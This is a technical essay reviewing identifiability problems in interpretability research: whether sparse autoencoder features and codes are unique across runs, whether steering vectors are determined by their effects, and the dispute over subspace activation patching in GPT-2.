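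Without sparsity, a dictionary and the covariance of the activations can leave the feature weights poorly determined, as a calculation from factor analysis shows. Nelson and colleagues use dictionaries with 4,096 features in 768 dimensions. Suppose the feature weights are uncorrelated, have equal variance and reproduce the activations without error. The activations then explain on average 768/4,096, or 19%, of the variance of each weight. For a feature with this R², two sets of weights could fit the dictionary and the covariance equally well and have a correlation as low as 2R² − 1, or about −0.6. Only sparsity can rule out most of these alternatives.

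Nelson and colleagues borrow those conditions from earlier work on sparse coding and restricted isometry, which they cite. They don't cite Wilson, Guttman or Comon.

### A condition for the features that occur

Checking the restricted isometry property directly would mean examining every set of 2k features. With 4,096 features and k = 40, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ such sets. Nelson and colleagues use a weaker condition. They take pairs of inputs that actually occur and require the property only for the features active on at least one input in the pair.

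They prove that if two autoencoders meet this relaxed condition and reconstruct every activation closely enough, their dictionaries and codes nearly agree. Inputs with the same k active features in one autoencoder, and sufficiently varied weights, span a k-dimensional subspace. The other autoencoder must span nearly the same subspace with k of its own features. If two such subspaces share exactly one feature, they meet in a line, which gives that feature's direction in both autoencoders.

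For this to work, each feature must have some pair of inputs that share only that feature. If two features always occur together, for example, the data can determine the plane they span but not their individual directions.

The weights must also vary enough within each active set. After the paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, translated the main parts of the argument into Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. They found that their original assumption about the weights was too weak. It guaranteed varied inputs for each active set in one autoencoder, but the proof needs varied inputs that also share an active set in the other. They repaired the proof with a stronger assumption.

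### Three changes to the autoencoder

TopK autoencoders allow only positive weights, so they often learn a feature and its near opposite as two columns. The cosine between them is close to −1, which violates any condition that limits overlap between columns. Nelson and colleagues therefore use AbsTopK, an existing variant that keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values and allows negative weights.

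They also add a training penalty on overlap. For each input, they take the 2k features with the largest weights before the encoder sets any to zero, and compute

tr(G²)/(2k) − 1,

where the matrix G holds the dot products between those features. This equals 2k − 1 times the average squared cosine between two different features in the set, so it is zero only if they are all perpendicular. They call the autoencoder with this penalty and AbsTopK an iSAE.

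A third change, used in the iSAE-ME version, is to have the encoder repeat its calculation five times, correcting the code at each step, as in a 2010 design by Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun. A single matrix multiplication is often too simple to find the best sparse code, even when the dictionary is known.

### Gains in stability and reconstruction

On artificial data from 4,096 random features, with 40 active per input, the average cosine between matched features from two runs rose from 0.61 with TopK to 0.94 with AbsTopK and 0.999 with iSAE-ME. The iSAE-ME codes were also nearly identical between runs. But the data favored AbsTopK over TopK from the start, because about half of the true weights were negative and a TopK autoencoder would have needed twice as many features to represent the data.

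Results on real activations were mixed. The next table shows results for Pythia-160M, with activations scaled to length 1. The last column gives an approximate number of shared features, calculated from the published overlap between active sets.

| Autoencoder | Squared reconstruction error | Overlap penalty | Cosine between dictionaries | Active features shared by two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
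| TopK | 0.166 | 0.183 | 0.81 | 23 of 40 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.183 | 0.87 | 31 of 40 |
| iSAE | 0.179 | 0.114 | 0.86 | 28 of 40 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.132 | 0.80 | 22 of 40 |

AbsTopK gave the most stable dictionary and codes, but had a slightly higher error. iSAE-ME had the lowest error, 11% below TopK, but two runs shared slightly fewer active features than with TopK. The distance between their codes, relative to the codes' average length, still fell from 0.49 to 0.30, so the runs may differ mostly in features with small weights. On DINOv2, an image model, iSAE had the most stable codes, while iSAE-ME again had the lowest error and the least overlap in active features between runs.

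The overlap penalty worked as designed. Its value for iSAE was close to 79/768, or 0.103, the expected value for 80 random directions in 768 dimensions. On Pythia, however, the codes were less stable than with AbsTopK alone. The penalty did help when Nelson and colleagues kept the dictionaries but computed the codes with orthogonal matching pursuit, a classical algorithm that adds one feature at a time. The number of shared features then rose from 23 to 26, although the dictionaries agreed slightly less. This is modest evidence that a stable dictionary is not enough to make the codes stable.

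Greater stability did not clearly make the features more useful. In a standard set of tests on Pythia, all four versions found known concepts about equally well. TopK was best at removing a spurious correlation from a probe by switching features off, scoring 0.38 against 0.29–0.35 for the others.

### Checking the assumptions on real activations

Anyone can compute the coherence of a learned dictionary, which is the largest absolute cosine between two of its features. Low coherence guarantees unique codes if

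coherence × (2k − 1) < 1.

For k = 40, coherence would have to be below 0.013. The formula for whitened vectors in a large vocabulary also applies here, and for 4,096 features in 768 dimensions it gives a root-mean-square cosine of at least 0.033. The largest cosine can't be smaller than that, so no dictionary of this size can meet the condition. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) gives a looser version with k − 1 in place of 2k − 1, but it would still require a coherence below 0.026, which is also impossible at this size.

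Low coherence is sufficient but not necessary for unique codes, so the codes may be unique even when coherence is high. Nobody can measure the coherence of the features a language model actually uses. Barez and colleagues think high coherence is probably unavoidable, because language models have complicated internal structure and correlated features. They describe recent work that fine-tunes the language model together with the autoencoder to keep the features nearly perpendicular. This makes the codes easier to identify, but the codes then describe the modified model instead of the original.

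The relaxed isometry condition can be only partly checked. Nelson and colleagues measure an average over the strongest features of single inputs, while the theorem depends on the worst case over pairs of inputs. These can differ greatly. For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, the average is 0.10, but the eigenvalues of G range from about 0.46 to 1.75, which makes δ about 0.75.

The measured reconstruction error is far too high for the theorem to apply. With activations of length 1 and k = 40, the assumptions imply that every error must have length at most 1/(24√40), or 0.0066, even with the most favourable values of the other constants. The lowest mean squared error on Pythia, 0.148, corresponds to a typical length of 0.38, almost 60 times the limit. iSAE-ME also exceeded the limit on the artificial data, with a typical error of about 0.03, but still recovered nearly the same features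 and codes in every run. The theorem explains why low error and low overlap should help, but it doesn't guarantee anything for these autoencoders.

Researchers can also look for pairs of inputs that share exactly one active feature. If one feature is active on every token, every pair shares it, so no other feature can meet the requirement of being the only one shared by some pair. The assumption about varied weights is much harder to check, because it concerns inputs with exactly the same 40 active features. There are more than 10⁹⁶ possible sets of 40, so most of those that occur in a sample probably occur too rarely to show how their weights vary.

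### The number of features

All these conditions take the size of the dictionary as given. Factor analysts also had to choose the number of factors, and by the 1960s Guttman, Kaiser and others had developed lower bounds on that number. One popular rule counts the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix that exceed 1. *Evaluation of factor analytic research procedures by means of simulated correlation matrices* points out that such bounds hold exactly for matrices constructed from the model, but that their relevance to observed data is uncertain. For example, if all the tests are unrelated, there are no common factors and every true eigenvalue is 1, but in a large sample about half of the sample eigenvalues will exceed 1 by chance.

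Factor analysis has a natural stopping point, when the factors explain all the correlations between tests. Sparse autoencoders have no equivalent, because a larger dictionary can usually reconstruct activations better. In *Stitching Sparse Autoencoders of Different Sizes* (2024), Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes trained on GPT-2 and Pythia-410M. Some features in the larger dictionaries matched features in the smaller ones. Others were narrower versions of them, a pattern called feature splitting. Still others captured information the smaller dictionaries had missed, and adding these to a smaller dictionary lowered its reconstruction error. A small dictionary can therefore omit features that matter for the task a researcher is studying.

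Larger dictionaries don't necessarily get closer to basic units either. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. It split a feature for "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

Sparsity favors including such compounds in a large dictionary. Representing Einstein by the three broader features uses three of the k features allowed to be active, while a single Einstein feature leaves two of those free for something else. But if one dictionary contained all four directions, and the Einstein direction were an exact weighted sum of the other three, those four columns would be linearly dependent, and codes with three or more active features would no longer be unique.

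Leask and colleagues recommend that researchers either choose the dictionary size that suits their task or look for basic units with other methods. Barez and colleagues advise describing a dictionary as one valid approximation among several. That advice seems right, and it implies a limit on identifiability. Even if every run with 4,096 features gave the same dictionary, one with 16,384 could divide the same activations differently.

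### Putting the features in order

Wang and colleagues try to make dictionaries more consistent by giving the features a fixed order. Their method extends the Matryoshka autoencoder, which trains nested groups of features so that each group can reconstruct the activations by itself. A Matryoshka autoencoder has only a handful of groups, while their method applies the same requirement to the first feature, the first two, the first three and so on.

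In a linear autoencoder with perpendicular features, this requirement removes rotational indeterminacy. If the first feature has to reconstruct the data as well as possible on its own, it must be the first principal component. By the same argument, each later feature must be the next principal component.

For sparse dictionaries, Wang and colleagues give a theorem that the ordered objective recovers the true features in order of frequency. They assume that the weights are non-negative and that any 2k columns of the true dictionary are linearly independent, and they use these assumptions to make the dictionary unique up to order and scale. The ordered objective would then determine only the order of the features.

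The theorem also fails without further conditions. For example, it fails when two equally common true features are 45 degrees apart and each input consists of exactly one of them with weight 1. With the true dictionary, the first feature alone reconstructs half the inputs perfectly and the other half not at all, so the average squared error is 0.5. Using both features gives an error of zero, so if the two cases count equally, the loss is 0.25. If the first feature instead lies halfway between the true ones and is used for every input, the error is sin²(22.5°), or 0.146, in both cases. This compromise direction therefore gives a lower loss than the true features.

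In experiments on artificial data, the ordered autoencoder's features had an average cosine of 0.81 with the true ones, compared with 0.48 for an ordinary TopK autoencoder. Features from two ordinary runs had a higher average cosine with each other (0.57) than with the true features, so agreement between runs doesn't show that they found the right features.

On Gemma-2 2B, ordered autoencoders were less stable overall than the Matryoshka versions. They were more stable over the first 1,024 of 4,096 features, but over the first 2,048 they were no more stable than one of the Matryoshka versions. Wang and colleagues found similar trends on Pythia-70M. Ordering thus seems to make the most important features more stable at the expense of later ones.

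### Reporting regions and subspaces

Another response is to stop interpreting features whose axes the data can't determine. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, use mixtures of factor analysers, a statistical model from 1996. It divides activation space into regions, each with its own centre μ and its own small factor analysis:

h = μ + Wf + e.

The columns of W span the directions in which activations vary within that region. Shafran and colleagues trained models with 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, with ten factors per region. Some regions covered a broad theme such as film genres, and others a single word such as "National". Rotating W leaves the fit unchanged, so the researchers treat the subspace as meaningful rather than its individual axes. With only ten factors and thousands of activation coordinates, the factor scores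 should also be nearly determinate if each factor affects many coordinates.

If activations came from a finite mixture of normal distributions, the centres and covariances of the regions would be unique up to order. Real activations need not follow such a mixture, and researchers still have to choose the number of regions and factors. When Shafran and colleagues increased the number of regions, more of them became narrow, especially in Gemma, a pattern that resembles feature splitting. The model also assumes that the noise is independent across activation columns. Rotating the activations can therefore change the subspaces it finds, even though the axes of the residual stream have no special meaning.

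The regions beat existing sparse autoencoders by 4–14 percentage points in tests of whether a method can locate and change a city's country, continent or language inside the model. Steering towards a region's centre also worked better than steering with sparse autoencoder features in most settings. Leaving out the subspaces and using only the centres hardly changed the results for cities in Gemma, but it cut accuracy on a multiple-choice task from 80% to 39%.

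Shafran and colleagues also report that 96% of their decomposition was interpretable, weighted by size, compared with 29% for sparse autoencoders. The comparison is uneven because the two methods produce different numbers of parts, which were judged differently. Their method splits an activation into a centre and a position within the region, and people judged the position by comparing it with nearby examples. Sparse autoencoders split an activation into many features, and a language model judged whether each feature's existing description matched the text.

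Shafran and colleagues don't always follow their own rule about subspaces. In the region for "National", they interpret one column of W as sports leagues and another as political bodies such as "Congress" and "Committee". A rotated W would fit equally well and could mix the two.

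## Whether intervention singles out one steering vector

Most classical warnings assume that the statistician can only observe. Spearman could not raise a pupil's general intelligence and see which test scores changed, but an interpretability researcher can add any vector to a network's activations and record exactly how the output changes. This might settle questions that activation data alone cannot. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) describes steering as a test of whether a representation is causally sufficient for a behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also counts full access and arbitrary interventions as advantages that interpretability has over other sciences.

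Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that interventions don't single out one steering vector either, because infinitely many vectors have the same effect.

### Vectors with the same effect

Suppose we add a small vector v to an activation vector h and measure m outputs, such as the scores (logits) of m possible next words. The outputs change by approximately Jv, where the Jacobian J is a matrix with m rows and d columns that holds the rate at which each output changes with each coordinate of h. If Ju = 0 for some vector u, then

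J(v + u) = Jv,

so v and v + u have the same effect on everything we measure. The vectors that J sends to zero form its null space.

If h has three dimensions and the single output is y = 2h₂ + h₃, then J = (0, 2, 1). Adding any of the vectors (0, 0, 1), (0, 0.5, 0) and (7, 1, −1) to h raises y by 1. These vectors differ only by combinations of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, −2), which J maps to zero. The change in y from adding a vector v determines only 2v₂ + v₃.

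Regression has the same problem, with the table of predictors X in place of J and the coefficients β in place of v. If we predict people's weight from their height in centimetres and their height in inches, the data determine 2.54β₁ + β₂ but not β₁ or β₂ separately. Statisticians call a weighted sum cᵀβ estimable if the data can determine it. This requires c to be a weighted sum of the rows of X. Otherwise there is some u with Xu = 0 and cᵀu ≠ 0, so β and β + u fit the data equally well but give different values of the weighted sum. *Identifiability Limits in Ultrasonic Microstructure Characterisation* (2026) gives an engineering example with three measurements and four unknown material properties, so at most three independent combinations of the properties are estimable.

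Collinearity is a milder problem. People's left and right legs are nearly but not exactly equal in length, so a regression can estimate a coefficient for each, but with large errors. If the noise has variance σ² and J multiplies the length of a direction by s (a singular value), the estimate of v along that direction has variance σ²/s². More data reduce this variance if s is small, but not if s is zero. Venkatesh and Kurapath derive this result from the regression form. They cite work on identifiability in latent variable models, but nothing on estimable functions or collinearity.

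What we measure determines which problem applies. A single score leaves d − 1 dimensions of v undetermined. But a language model has many more possible next words than dimensions, so the full set of logits could determine v completely. Venkatesh and Kurapath infer a large null space from the activations on 200 prompts, which varied noticeably along only 57–63 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions. This is weak evidence, because the covariance of activations shows which directions they vary along, not which directions affect the output. With one activation vector per prompt, the covariance also couldn't have revealed more than 199 dimensions. They acknowledge that they didn't verify that the directions in which activations don't vary are the same as those that don't affect the output. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) found no part of GPT-2's residual stream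 after layer 8 that all later components ignore. So for full logits, the problem is probably closer to collinearity.

### Five traits in two models

Venkatesh and Kurapath steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at a middle layer towards formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. Each steering vector v was the mean difference over 50 pairs of prompts, and classifiers scored the resulting texts for the trait. The effect sizes below are differences between average scores, divided by the standard deviation. By convention, values below 0.2 are negligible.

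| Vector compared with v | Effect size |
|---|---|
| v plus a random perpendicular vector, average of 10 | 0.06–0.19 |
| v plus a random perpendicular vector, average of 50 | 0.08–0.29 |
| First principal component of the same activations | 0.01–0.25 |
| v plus a random perpendicular vector, on three sets of prompts | Mostly small, up to about 0.7 |

The averages over ten perturbations were about 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. With 100 test prompts and independent scores, chance alone would give about 0.11, so the perturbations had no clear effect. Results were similar across steering strengths.

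However, we would expect this even in a network that reads formality along exactly one direction. A random vector in 4,096 dimensions typically changes any one score by 1/64 as much as the most effective vector of the same length. The test therefore confirms that many vectors work, but it isn't evidence against the network reading a single direction.

The perturbations did change the output in other ways. When Venkatesh and Kurapath added a perpendicular vector of the same length as v, the logits moved by 54–105% of the distance v had moved them. Replacing v with a random vector moved the logits even further, which they emphasise, but replacement also removes v's own effect. If v moves the logits by a, a random vector moves them by b, and the two changes are perpendicular, the replacement should move them by √(a² + b²). All ten published distances are within 13% of this value. The perpendicular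 vectors seem to disturb the model about as much as any random vector would, and the classifiers don't detect this.

The comparison with PCA has another problem. The cosines between v and the principal component ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the scores were always similar. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary. If the component raises formality as much as v does, its opposite should lower it, so about half of the ten comparisons should show large differences, but none did. The simplest explanation is that neither vector changed the scores much. Venkatesh and Kurapath write that steering reliably shifts behaviour, but their tables of effect sizes compare steered texts only with each other.

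They attribute the values near 0.7, for truthfulness and agreeableness on the original kind of prompt, to noisy classifiers. But noise increases the standard deviation, which should make the effect size smaller.

Sadeghi and Becker's transfer experiment is better evidence that different vectors can have similar steering effects, because vectors nearly perpendicular to Gemma's own mean difference still steered sentiment.

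Venkatesh and Kurapath concede that their proof covers only small changes and that they tested only two models, at middle layers. They also leave open whether constraints such as sparsity or independence could make steering vectors identifiable. They object to interpreting a steering vector as the model's representation of a concept, but not to using it for control.

### More measurements and larger pushes

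Each additional output adds a row to J, and so does each additional prompt, because the Jacobian depends on h. Additional rows can shrink the null space but never enlarge it. Suppose a second prompt in the three-dimensional example has J = (1, 0, 1). The only vectors that both Jacobians map to zero are multiples of (2, 1, −2). A third prompt with J = (1, 1, 0) maps those multiples to nonzero values, except for the zero vector, so v is then fully determined.

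*Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives a physical example. A robot that measures only its distance to one beacon can't detect a small sideways step, but it can if it also measures its distance to a second beacon in another direction.

Venkatesh and Kurapath reply that more prompts won't help if all prompts share the same null space. That is true, but their illustration assumes that every prompt measures the same 139 dimensions. Testing this assumption would require comparing the Jacobians of different prompts.

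Nonlinearity limits the argument further. If the robot is 5 metres from the beacon, a sideways step of 10 centimetres changes the distance by only a millimetre, but one of 3 metres changes it by 83 centimetres. Two states can also be distinguishable when the derivative is zero. *Recoverability Is a Subspace Property* (2026) gives the example of c³, which has derivative zero at c = 0 but a different value for every c. Steering vectors are often long, so a strong push may distinguish vectors that a weak one can't. But a strong push may also produce activations that never occur in normal use, and the network's response to those is weak evidence of how it normally works.

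### Underspecification and overdetermination

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why several explanations may fit. With underspecification, the evidence is too weak to choose between them, and the remedy is to restrict which explanations are allowed. With overdetermination, the network contains several mechanisms that are each sufficient for the behaviour, and the remedy is more targeted intervention.

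One way to single out a steering vector is to choose the shortest one with the desired effect. In the three-dimensional example, the shortest vector that raises y by 1 is (0, 0.4, 0.2). This choice is unique, but it reflects our preference for short vectors and would change if we rescaled the coordinates.

The paper illustrates overdetermination with a network in which two units, A and B, both copy an input X that is 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either unit is 1. If we switch off B, the output still equals X, so A alone seems to explain the behaviour. If we switch off A instead, B alone seems to explain it. The two explanations are equally simple, so we can't use simplicity to choose between them. But if we set A to 1 while X is 0, the output becomes 1, which wouldn't happen if B alone explained the behaviour. Setting B to 1 rules out A alone in the same way, leaving only the explanation that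 includes both units.

Two steering vectors may have similar effects, such as making a text formal, through different pathways, so the success of one isn't evidence against the other. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions would tell the pathways apart.

### Does subspace patching mislead?

Researchers can also take the value to insert from another input. Activation patching runs a network on one input but replaces part of its activations with those from a second input. To patch along a unit vector v, they replace only the component along v:

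h + (vᵀh′ − vᵀh)v,

where h′ comes from the second input. Distributed alignment search trains v so that this replacement changes the output as desired.

Makelov and colleagues argue that such a direction can work without being part of the network's normal computation. Their toy network turns a number x into h = (x, 0, x) and outputs y = 2h₂ + h₃ = x. Unit 1 has no effect on the output, unit 2 is always zero, and unit 3 carries x to the output. If we patch from x = 5 into x = 1 along (1, 1, 0)/√2, the activation becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 5, the same as if we had patched unit 3. The patch uses the difference in unit 1 to activate unit 2, which they call a dormant pathway.

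They found the same pattern in GPT-2 on unfinished sentences that mention Mary and John and then have John give something to someone, where the model should answer "Mary". They trained directions to control which name the model picks, using information about the order of the names. The table shows how much patching lowered the log-odds of the correct name, as a percentage of their original value. Above 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name.

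| What they patched | MLP at layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only its part that later components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only its part that they ignore | 0% | 13.9% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

For the MLP, the part that doesn't affect later components is the null space of the layer's output matrix, which has at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions. For the residual stream, it is only the part that doesn't affect three attention heads known to copy the name. Most of the MLP direction's effect depends on its component in the null space, and patching the whole MLP doesn't help. Makelov and colleagues even found such directions after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

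In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and treat these directions as facts about distributed representations. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a good direction may include some of them. In the toy network, even unit 3, which Makelov and colleagues accept as genuine, has an ignored part. Removing it leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and Wu and colleagues calculate that only 20% of the effect remains.

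That calculation keeps the shortened vector at its new length. If we scale it back to length 1, as patching along a direction normally requires, the full effect returns. But the same happens with the disputed direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, because when there is only one output, the part of a direction that affects it always lies along J. So the test can't distinguish the two directions in the toy network, although it can in GPT-2, where the MLP has many outputs.

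Wu and colleagues also point out that patching the MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, and they interpret this as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components share this task, so one that shifts the log-odds by almost half is important. The result for the whole MLP seems more relevant to whether the layer normally contributes, and it supports Makelov and colleagues. Wu and colleagues' criticism of a separate experiment on factual recall is stronger. Each direction in that experiment was trained on a single pair of facts, so it may have learned only to return one answer.

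Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the MLP might instead contain two real signals that cancel, but they consider this unlikely. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that for small changes, the effects of patching the perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching all of it. In the toy network, patching everything raises the output by 4, and patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2, (1, −1, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 1) changes it by 4, −4 and 4, respectively. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the combined effect of the other parts has the opposite sign.

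Training can favour such parts. On movie reviews, Tanyel and Ayvaz used distributed alignment search to find a direction just before the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B. Patching it moved the log-odds 3.0 times as far as patching the whole activation. Across six small models, the factor ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. The usual training objective keeps rewarding larger effects. Most of the excess disappeared when they instead trained the direction to match the effect of the whole activation, so a larger effect is not in itself evidence of a better direction.

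### What an intervention does establish

Researchers can use interventions to determine how a chosen output responds to every direction. For one prompt and one output, J is a single row, the gradient, which they can calculate exactly. Calculating it would distinguish the two hypothetical networks that had the same mean difference and within-class covariance but used their columns differently. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) similarly needed interventions to show that its best probe was not its best steering vector.

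But the gradient doesn't show whether normal inputs move activations along a direction. In the toy network, the output responds most strongly to unit 2, whose activation never changes. To claim that a network uses v, researchers must also show that v carries the relevant differences between normal inputs, and that later components respond to those differences.

Makelov and colleagues provide this kind of evidence for their residual-stream direction. The direction separated the two orders of names, and its cosine with the gradient of the name-copying heads' attention was 0.78. Its component in the subspace those heads read had 91% of the direction's full length, compared with about half for a random direction. This supports the claim that GPT-2 uses something close to that direction for this task. Without such evidence, a successful steering test shows only that adding v has the measured effect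 at that layer and strength on those prompts.
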